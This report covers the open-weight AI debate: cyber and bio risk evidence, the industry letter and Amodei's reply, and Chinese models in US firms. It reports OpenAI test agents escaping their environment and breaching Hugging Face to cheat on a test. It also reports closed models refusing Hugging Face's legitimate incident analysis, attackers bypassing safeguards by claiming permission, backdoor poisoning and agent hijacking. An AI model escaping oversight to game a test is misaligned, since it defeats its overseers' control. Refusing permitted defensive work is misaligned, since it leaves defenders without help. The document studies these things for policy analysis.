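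China gains nothing by restricting releases on its own, because the American model is already out. If both countries restrict releases, they gain seven months, much more than the sum of what each could gain separately. Each therefore has a reason to restrict releases only if the other does, and China's proposal to limit exports of AI hacking tools makes joint restriction easier to imagine. Even then, the delay lasts only until a developer outside both countries catches up.

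In late 2026 China's open-weight models were ahead of America's. K3.1 Pro came out 27 days before Ergo and scored higher on Raschka's index, so by that measure blocking Ergo would not have delayed open-weight progress. If American open-weight models keep Ergo's lag of 175 days, one will match Fable 5.1 in late February 2027, 111 days after K3.1 Pro did. Blocking K3.1 Pro might therefore have delayed an open-weight match for Fable 5.1 by that long. But another Chinese company could match it sooner, and only Beijing could have stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro.

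How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can do in that time. A software company can fix many flaws in two months. Biological defences take longer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that defences against an engineered virus would take years to build even in the best case, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Even the seven months in the example would be too short for that threat.

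### Who can run the model after release

Downloading a large model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommend using at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for it. Each chip holds 288 gigabytes, so the weights alone would fill more than five. Serving many customers takes several such sets of chips.

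A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for China's security, because most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a threatening scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for rival states, but less so for criminals, who may need only one successful attack.

A criminal doesn't have to buy the chips either, because hosting companies run the models for customers. Most of K3's first hosts charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Willison. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. A host can monitor its customers and ban them, but someone who wants to avoid that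 can rent chips and run a private copy, which costs more and takes more skill.

Smaller models need less equipment but are further behind. On the index Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best one that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

Hardware becomes a weaker obstacle over time because the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost around $20 per million tokens in 2023 and $0.40 in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year. Someone with a good gaming computer may therefore wait several months longer for the same ability than a hosting company's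 customer, but can then use it without being monitored.

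## Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers

In July 2026 a large group of technology companies argued that open weights are valuable for defence because security teams can run downloaded models privately. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that attackers, who can do the same, might gain more. The evidence gives the companies some support in cybersecurity but much less in biology, where defences take far longer to build.

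### The industry letter of 24 July

American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models when Nvidia posted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked policymakers not to prohibit open weights or restrict them prematurely. They argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They added that many outside researchers can examine an open-weight model, find its flaws and develop safeguards, as programmers have done with open-source software. They also argued that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

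The signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. They also claimed less than some of their supporters do. A bank may need a strong model to defend itself even if criminals gain more from it.

The first version of the letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August and credited Microsoft with coordinating the letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy with a longer list of signatories, adds Amazon, SpaceX, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. Microsoft later closed the list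 at more than 270 signatories, and Anthropic was not among them.

Many signatories would lose money from a ban. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers. Replit, which sells a tool for building software, buys its AI from others. Its president told Forlini that Chinese models could push prices down (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026).

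OpenAI's motive is less obvious, because it mostly sells closed models. On the day the letter appeared, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* listed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the companies with most to gain from a crackdown, but two of the three signed the letter within days. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may fear government control over which models companies can offer. The security argument may still be right, but the 270 signatures are better evidence of a shared commercial interest than of how attackers and defenders use models.

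### Amodei's reply

Amodei answered on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

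He disagreed about powerful models. He wrote that open weights potentially carry more risk than closed ones because developers can do little to guard them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. He rejected the idea that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and gave biology as his main example.

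Amodei called the balance an empirical question and wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The signatories also favoured testing, but wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two sides therefore differ mainly over what should happen while the evidence is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since strong free models compete with Claude.

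### Software: quick fixes, slow installation

Defenders have an advantage in software because a company that finds a flaw in its product can write one fix and send it to every customer. A model that finds flaws quickly can therefore make a program safer for everyone, if defenders use the model first. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot adds that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

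But a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes attackers who exploit this automatically. Their program, exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw, writes an attack and runs it. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google had not previously seen attackers do all this without a human. The program used several frontier models and locally run models. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

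Google also found that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Exploits for zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists, reached 22 in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. August may have been unusual, and the totals do not separate open-weight models from closed ones. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told the Hindustan Times (*Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*) that attackers still mostly target known but unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

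Defenders also have to deal with attacks that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, people posted hundreds of AI-written exploits that failed, and security researchers had to check each one.

Whether open weights help defenders more than attackers depends heavily on how quickly people install patches. A large software company can use a closed model to find a flaw and publish the fix the same week, but a hospital with an old server and no security staff may not install that fix for months. An open-weight model won't help the hospital unless someone there has time to use it.

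### Attacks that used open-weight models

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, documented an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who used DeepSeek to choose targets and run attacks. The attacker sent orders over Telegram to a program that passed them to the model. In a session on 7 May 2026, DeepSeek searched for popular products with known flaws and chose n8n, a tool for automating office work. The makers of n8n had already patched the flaws, but DeepSeek probed roughly 40 systems and found three still running vulnerable versions. Most of the systems did not respond.

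The attempt failed because the n8n forms it needed were either behind a login or not publicly accessible. The attacker had more success working manually, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. Unit 42 learned this because the AI agent accidentally put the attacker's files on the public internet.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, but this attacker used the company's API, so DeepSeek could have monitored the account and closed it. The attacker also tried OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. This case compares a strict service with a lax one, so it is weak evidence of what the attacker would have done with a private copy.

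NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that, according to the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. The firm could not always identify which model the groups used, but says they favour DeepSeek because it is cheap, adaptable and lightly guarded. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, which it considers too expensive for hackers to run. One group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

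Attackers have used closed models in many other cases. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a study by Cisco's security researchers, analysed records that attackers had left on machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Most attackers got past the safeguards just by saying they had permission. One gave up on a censored model and finished the job with an uncensored version. Skilled attackers built sophisticated tools, while novices produced programs that worked poorly and could not improve them.

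Some attackers steal access to AI models. Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and an attacker's program sent it instructions to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners. Such programs look for both badly secured servers running open-weight models and companies' paid accounts with closed providers, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). The attacker avoids a ban and leaves the victim to pay for the computing.

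| Attackers | Models | Access | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, September 2025 | Claude | Closed service | About 30 targets, a few breached |
| Attacker in Zhuhai, May 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Developer's API | AI attacks failed, manual ones succeeded |
| Chinese state-affiliated groups | DeepSeek and others | Often unknown | Number of attacks more than doubled |
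| Operator of exploit_agent, 2026 | Several frontier and local models | Mixed | Automated attacks on web applications |

It is unclear from these cases whether attackers use open-weight or closed models more. Closed providers can see misuse on their own services and publish reports about it, but nobody monitors a private copy of an open-weight model, so investigators probably undercount those models. Biasini's records have a similar bias because they come from machines with cloud-based tools. The cases do show that closing every model would not keep AI out of cyberattacks.

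### How Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills with their refusals reduced, and later confirmed that the models had escaped the test environment through an unknown flaw in another company's software (OpenAI, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat. They had inferred that the site might hold the answers to their test.

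Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. The company's staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what the agents had done. They first sent the material to closed models, but it contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

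The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen passwords and keys in it left the company. It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency. The training organisation SANS draws the same lesson.

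The case supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need open weights. It also supports their warning about closed models, because the attacking agents ran on closed models inside a leading company. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that a ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face the one it used.

Hugging Face's investigation is a single case, and the company has far more AI expertise and hardware than most victims. Forlini names only Anthropic's models, so another provider's models might have done the work. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to a programme that lets vetted defenders use its models for security work. Arranging such access in advance could have prevented the refusals, although Hugging Face would still have had to send the log to the provider. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on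 hosted models.

The case also does not show whether defenders benefit more than attackers. A few weeks earlier, hackers on Russian-language forums had been discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Removing GLM-5.2 would have hurt both Hugging Face and those hackers.

### Biology: whether models help novices

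Protecting people against a new virus takes longer than sending out a software patch. After scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, vaccine makers took about 11 months to win the first approvals in Britain and the United States, despite enormous public funding. Making and delivering billions of doses took longer. Governments stockpile some vaccines, such as the one for smallpox, but stockpiled vaccines may not work against an engineered virus.

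A model can shorten vaccine design, but clinical trials, manufacturing and delivery would still take time. Established vaccine laboratories could use closed models through vetted access. Open weights therefore help defenders less in biology than in software. How much they help attackers depends on whether a model can help someone carry out the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading closed models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone with a harmless virus on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

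Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

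*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using models and using only the internet, while 47 with scientific and programming experience each usually did one longer task. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

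The difference between the two results makes sense if knowledge is only part of the problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue that an untrained person often lacks skill more than knowledge. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but the user still has to do it without contaminating them. Amodei's scenario of rapid attack depends on future models overcoming this obstacle, and neither trial showed that the models of mid-2025 had done so.

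This is limited reassurance for the end of 2026. Open-weight models have since caught up with the closed models of mid-2025 in general ability, and closed models have moved further ahead. Both trials studied novices, whereas a trained biologist already has the manual skills and may need only the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A developer that publishes weights cannot rely on such safeguards, since users can remove them.

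Safeguards on closed models were also weak in Zhang and colleagues' study. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models. If that was typical, an open-weight model of equal ability would have added little risk in mid-2025. The difference in risk between open and closed models has probably grown since, because Anthropic and others have tightened their filters.

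### Concentration of power

The argument about single points of failure also concerns power. If only a few companies hold capable models, they can set prices, decide which uses to allow and cut off customers. A government can then control access by pressuring those companies. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing security concerns, effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. The administration could not have deleted an open-weight model that users had already downloaded to their own machines.

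The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that open models guard against top-down control, including government interference with access to information. Open models also give people a choice when they dislike how one company's model answers. A newspaper that criticises the government, for example, has reason to want a model that officials cannot have shut down.

Amodei mainly fears a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States and uses them for military dominance or repression. He argues that open release hardly matters in that case, because a developer might train the most dangerous model in secret and give it only to China's army and security ministry. He would limit such a government's power by denying it advanced chips. This is a sound reply to anyone who expects open weights to restrain a hostile state,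 but it does not address the power of a few American companies over their own customers.

Open weights also spread power less widely than the signatories suggest. Few people own the chips needed to run Kimi K3, so its release gives power to hosting companies and chipmakers as well as to users. Customers gain a choice of hosts, but they still depend on large developers for the next model, and those developers can stop publishing weights.

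A popular open-weight model can become a single point of failure, because thousands of altered versions may inherit any hidden flaw and the developer cannot repair them all. Open weights therefore protect users better against losing access than against shared flaws.

The most serious objection is that open release may also give individuals the power to cause mass harm. The case for spreading power is strong for models that cannot do this, and Amodei accepts much of it. But if a model could help a small group start a pandemic, wider access would reduce the danger of concentrated power while increasing the danger of a pandemic.

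### Measurements that would settle the disagreements

| Disagreement | What to measure | Result that would favour open release |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains more in software | Time from a patch to the first working attack, and to installation on most exposed systems, before and after a major release | Installation speeds up more than attacks do |
| Whether defenders need open weights | How well similar security teams handle the same incident with an open-weight model and with vetted access to a closed one | Teams with open weights do as well or better |
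| Whether outside examination makes models safer | Flaws that outsiders find in each kind of model, and the share of copies in use that receive a fix | Outsiders find more, and most copies receive the fix |
| Whether a release helps people make biological weapons | Success in harmless laboratory tasks with a current open-weight model whose refusals have gone | Little gain for novices or trained biologists |
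| Whether open weights limit concentration | How quickly customers resume work after losing a closed model, and how many hosts they can choose from | Most resume quickly and have several hosts |

The laboratory trial would have to be much larger than Hong and colleagues' study, which had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5% significance threshold.

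To tell whether open weights contribute to cyberattacks, investigators would need to record which model an attacker used and whether it ran on a provider's service, a host's servers or a private machine. Without those records, they could not tell whether a rise in attacks after a release was due to the model or to one of many other possible causes. Testing a model before release can show what it can do, but not how many attackers and defenders will use it.

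Measurements could show how much open weights limit the power of companies and governments, and how much they raise the risk of a catastrophe. People who agreed on both could still disagree about how much of that risk to accept.

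## Chinese open-weight models in American companies: the risks and the proposed limits

Hugging Face used a Chinese model in an emergency, but many American companies use such models every day. In November 2026 two House committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems, and officials were considering requiring private companies to disclose their use. A company can avoid some of the risks by running the model on its own machines, but other risks are in the weights themselves, and the public evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

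### Three companies and their reasons

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. They asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

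Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. It told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". According to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, Airbnb also says that most of its AI work runs on American models and that approved American providers host the few Chinese models it uses.

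DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, and one of its founders said that an internal system sends some tasks to Kimi. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. It has since told the committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August, so Cursor has an in-house alternative that most users of Chinese models lack.

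In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the two chairmen, both Republicans, accept that companies choose Chinese models for ordinary reasons: competitive ability, lower cost and greater customisation. Permissive licences add to the appeal. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (Manhattan Institute) reports that, among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, against 29% of American ones.

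### What router data miss

Most public data on model use comes from routers such as OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of OpenRouter's token requests from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In the week to 3 December, models from Chinese developers produced 73% of all tokens on OpenRouter and models from American developers produced 19%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup*.

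OpenRouter does not record the use of Qwen by companies that run it on their own servers, so the committees warned that router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. But the data also omit the use of American models by companies that buy directly from Anthropic and by people who talk to ChatGPT. OpenRouter's customers use a service that makes it easy to switch models, and they probably care more about price than most companies do. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, used broader measures and found that American models had 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

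Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. Between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, paid tokens on OpenRouter rose 44-fold but spending rose only 7.6-fold, because the average price of a token fell by 83%.

Some writers have applied such figures too broadly. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, writes that Chinese models went from 1% of global AI workloads in late 2024 to 30% a year later. The Manhattan Institute gives almost the same numbers, 1.2% and peaks of nearly 30%, but for OpenRouter alone. The router figures show that many developers pick Chinese models when they can switch freely, but they don't measure what share of American companies use them.

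### How large the price gap is

The committees called cost a "major part" of the appeal of Chinese models and found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. The saving per task is smaller if the cheaper model needs more tokens to finish the same job. For example, a model priced at a thirtieth as much per token that uses three times as many tokens costs a tenth as much per task.

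Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought Kimi K3 was "very token hungry". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites measurements by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was about half the price of Opus but only 10% cheaper than OpenAI's model. Earlier Chinese open-weight models were much cheaper than K3.

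Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run a model itself. The price gap may also be temporary. Instapundit's *America's AI Regulation Should Be Rooted in Free Enterprise Principles* quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that Chinese models are cheaper to run. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic charge far more than they would if they had enough computing power to meet demand.

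### Data sent to China

Five concerns recur in the American debate. How much each one matters depends on who runs the model.

| Concern | Developer's own service in China | American host | Company's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent to China | Yes | No, if the host keeps the data | No |
| Hidden behaviour | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Insecure code | Possible | Possible | Possible |
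| Censorship | In the weights, and the service can add filters | In the weights | In the weights, but the company can retrain them |
| Supplier withdraws | Access can end at once | Current model remains, future ones may not come | Current model remains, future ones may not come |

DeepSeek's policy is to store all user data in mainland China, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*. China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work, so an employee who pastes a customer list into DeepSeek's app puts it within reach of the Chinese authorities. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that American models also take in users' data and that their makers don't explain how they use it. Her complaint about privacy is fair, but it doesn't remove the concern that a foreign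 intelligence service could obtain the data.

When House committees began investigating Airbnb and Cursor's parent company, lawmakers were worried about sharing data with AI companies in China, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. That concern doesn't apply to a model that an American company runs on its own servers. The weights cannot open a network connection. The program that runs the model can, and so can an agent with permission to browse the web or send email, but the company can block outgoing traffic. Airbnb largely avoids the problem because its Qwen models run at American providers.

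### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a harmful response that a model gives only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger are likely to miss the backdoor. The committees warned that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

Researchers at Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have shown that as few as 250 poisoned documents in the training data can plant a backdoor. They tested a harmless one, a phrase that made models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish. This result is better evidence of a danger from outsiders, who could slip 250 documents into anyone's training data, than from Chinese developers, because a developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could train it on as many examples as it liked.

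The Manhattan Institute acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in a Chinese model. It argues that users still shouldn't bear the burden of proof once these models reach water and electricity systems. Uren calls the committees' treatment of the risk "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could contain problems that are hard to find. The committees' report has a classified annex, so they may have evidence they cannot publish. Chinese developers, unlike American ones, also have a legal duty to help Chinese intelligence, which is a greater concern for a power station than for a delivery app.

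DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything a model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. It accepts only secure file formats; some older formats can run hidden code when opened. It also checks each file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it, but not that the developer trained the model honestly. Limits on what the model can do protect better against a backdoor, because they work whatever triggers it.

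An attacker can make a model act against its user even if the model has no backdoor. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent obeys them when it reads the text. When the American testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, agents built on them were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents built on leading American models. With common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

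OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the test, so open weights did not cause this weakness. The Manhattan Institute suggests that DeepSeek's weak safeguards may be deliberate Chinese policy. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek spent less on safety training, and CAISI's results fit both explanations. CAISI tested models from 2025, so a company choosing a model in December 2026 needs newer tests.

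### Insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek R1 wrote worse code when a request mentioned a subject sensitive in China, such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even when the subject had nothing to do with the task. The model became up to 50% more likely to produce severe flaws, such as a password written into the program. In June 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported a similar effect in three of four Chinese coding models when the prompt said that the user worked for the American government. The vulnerability score of code from one of the three, Qwen3-Coder, rose by 130%.

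Both figures are relative. If a model writes severely flawed code in 20 of 100 attempts, a 50% rise means it does so in 30. "Up to" means CrowdStrike's figure comes from the worst case. The results still matter, because a company that builds software for a government agency can hardly avoid telling the model who the software is for.

Neither test shows that anyone intended the effect. Training a model to avoid political subjects could disturb its other work whenever those subjects come up, which would explain CrowdStrike's result better than Booz Allen's. To find out whether the problem is limited to Chinese models, a tester would have to give American models the same prompts, and also try prompts that describe users from other governments. Each prompt needs many repetitions because a model's code varies from run to run. A company can run a small version of this test on its own tasks, and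 can scan and review all code, whichever model wrote it.

### Censorship

CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. This also happened in English and with downloaded weights, so at least part of the bias comes from training and not from filters on DeepSeek's service.

The bias matters much more in a history tutor or a news summary than in an agent that handles refunds. A company can also reduce it by fine-tuning the model, though this removes only the bias that the company knows to look for. In February 2025, for example, the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the original avoided.

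### Dependence on a supplier who may stop publishing

The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Congress received a warning about Huawei in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that models could be harder to remove, because people alter and rename them and build them into other products.

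They also see a deliberate strategy, which researchers at a Chinese state academy described as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. New licences such as Moonshot's already require some large users to negotiate. According to Fortune (2026), the analyst Bresnick saw early signs that Chinese officials were debating whether to keep foreigners from the most advanced models. Beijing has since proposed export controls of its own.

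The comparison with Huawei is only partly right because a Chinese model can be easier to replace than Huawei equipment. Carriers had to send workers up towers to replace equipment, while a company that uses a model through a hosting service can switch to another by changing its software. Switching takes longer if the company has fine-tuned the model, because it must repeat the training and testing, which the committees estimate can take months. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, a company could keep using the weights it had already downloaded, which would give it time to switch while its old model slowly became outdated.

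American suppliers are not fully dependable either. After the administration forced two Claude models off the market in June, senators warned about a "black-box U.S. Government process" that could make American models seem at risk of sudden shutdown. A company can limit this risk by making sure it can switch models quickly, wherever its current one comes from.

### Limits in force and limits under discussion

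Private companies in the United States are allowed to use Chinese models, according to a July CNBC article that Slashdot carried. Existing limits mainly concern the government's own systems and exports to the Chinese developers.

| Limit | Legal basis | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Export control law | In force for Zhipu; officials have threatened to list others |
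| Ban in federal systems | Act of Congress for the military, Homeland Security order for civilian agencies | In force for DeepSeek; the committees want to cover all Chinese models |
| Removal from critical infrastructure | Probably new rules or legislation | Recommended by the committees |
| Official warnings | Agencies' ordinary power to publish advice | In use |
| Liability for hosts | Probably new legislation | An idea, with milder testing standards proposed |
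| Public disclosure by companies | None announced | Discussed by officials |

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. It doesn't restrict what Americans take from those organisations, so Hugging Face could still download GLM-5.2 although its developer, Zhipu (Z.ai), is on the list. Listing Moonshot could make it harder for the company to get chips and American cloud services, and might frighten customers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from running Kimi. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that when Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation in July, he also put listings "on the table".

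The Commerce Department has another power that is better suited to restricting private use. Under rules that date from 2019, it can prohibit dealings in technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used these rules to ban sales of the Russian antivirus program Kaspersky. Applying them to model weights that anyone can download would raise constitutional questions.

Governments can control their own purchases more easily. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The committees want to extend this to every Chinese-developed model, in federal systems and in work under federal contracts. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees also want to remove the models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and prohibit spending federal cybersecurity grants on them.

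Officials would first have to find the Chinese models in use. In September, two months before the committees made their recommendation, Reuters reported that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Officials would also have to decide when a modified model no longer counts as Chinese. Anysphere continued training Kimi K2.5 before selling it as Composer 2, and the Manhattan Institute reports that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. Companies could easily avoid a ban that ignored derived models, but extending it to all of them would cover some American products.

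Agencies can issue warnings without new legislation. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published joint advice about distillation by Chinese companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to go further and publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release (CNAS (2026)). Three days is enough for standard tests of hacking skill, but not for a serious search for backdoors. Companies might take too much reassurance from an early assessment that didn't cover backdoors.

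The same think tank wants the department to set testing practices for cloud companies that offer models from untrusted developers. Making hosts legally liable for harm would go much further. A host that had to pay for harm caused by a model's insecure code would test the model more carefully or stop offering it. But if American hosts dropped Chinese models, some customers would use the developers' own services in China, which would send their data there, and others would run private copies that nobody monitors.

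On 18 November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. According to NDTV, officials saw this as a way to discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

Disclosure would give customers information they cannot find themselves. The committees had to investigate for months to learn what three companies were using. But a company may not know which model its supplier's software contains, and a simple notice would not distinguish Airbnb's Qwen, which runs in America, from an app that sends data to China. It would be more useful to disclose who runs the model and where the data goes. Critics would probably also object that the government was forcing companies to speak.

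### The dispute over Dean Ball's remarks

On Friday 17 July, a day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Ball posted a long comment on the model. He had joined OpenAI that month, after working on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. According to Mint's *Top American AI execs sound alarm on Chinese models*, he predicted that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service, and called this a "dystopian hellscape". He argued that companies cannot finance better models if nobody pays much for AI.

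Ball also said that government agencies could discourage the use of Chinese models just by suggesting that "there may be backdoors in Chinese AI models", adding that "it needn't be that well justified". Global Times' *Chinese AI company's success rattles OpenAI executive* quotes both phrases and treats them as a call for the government to act.

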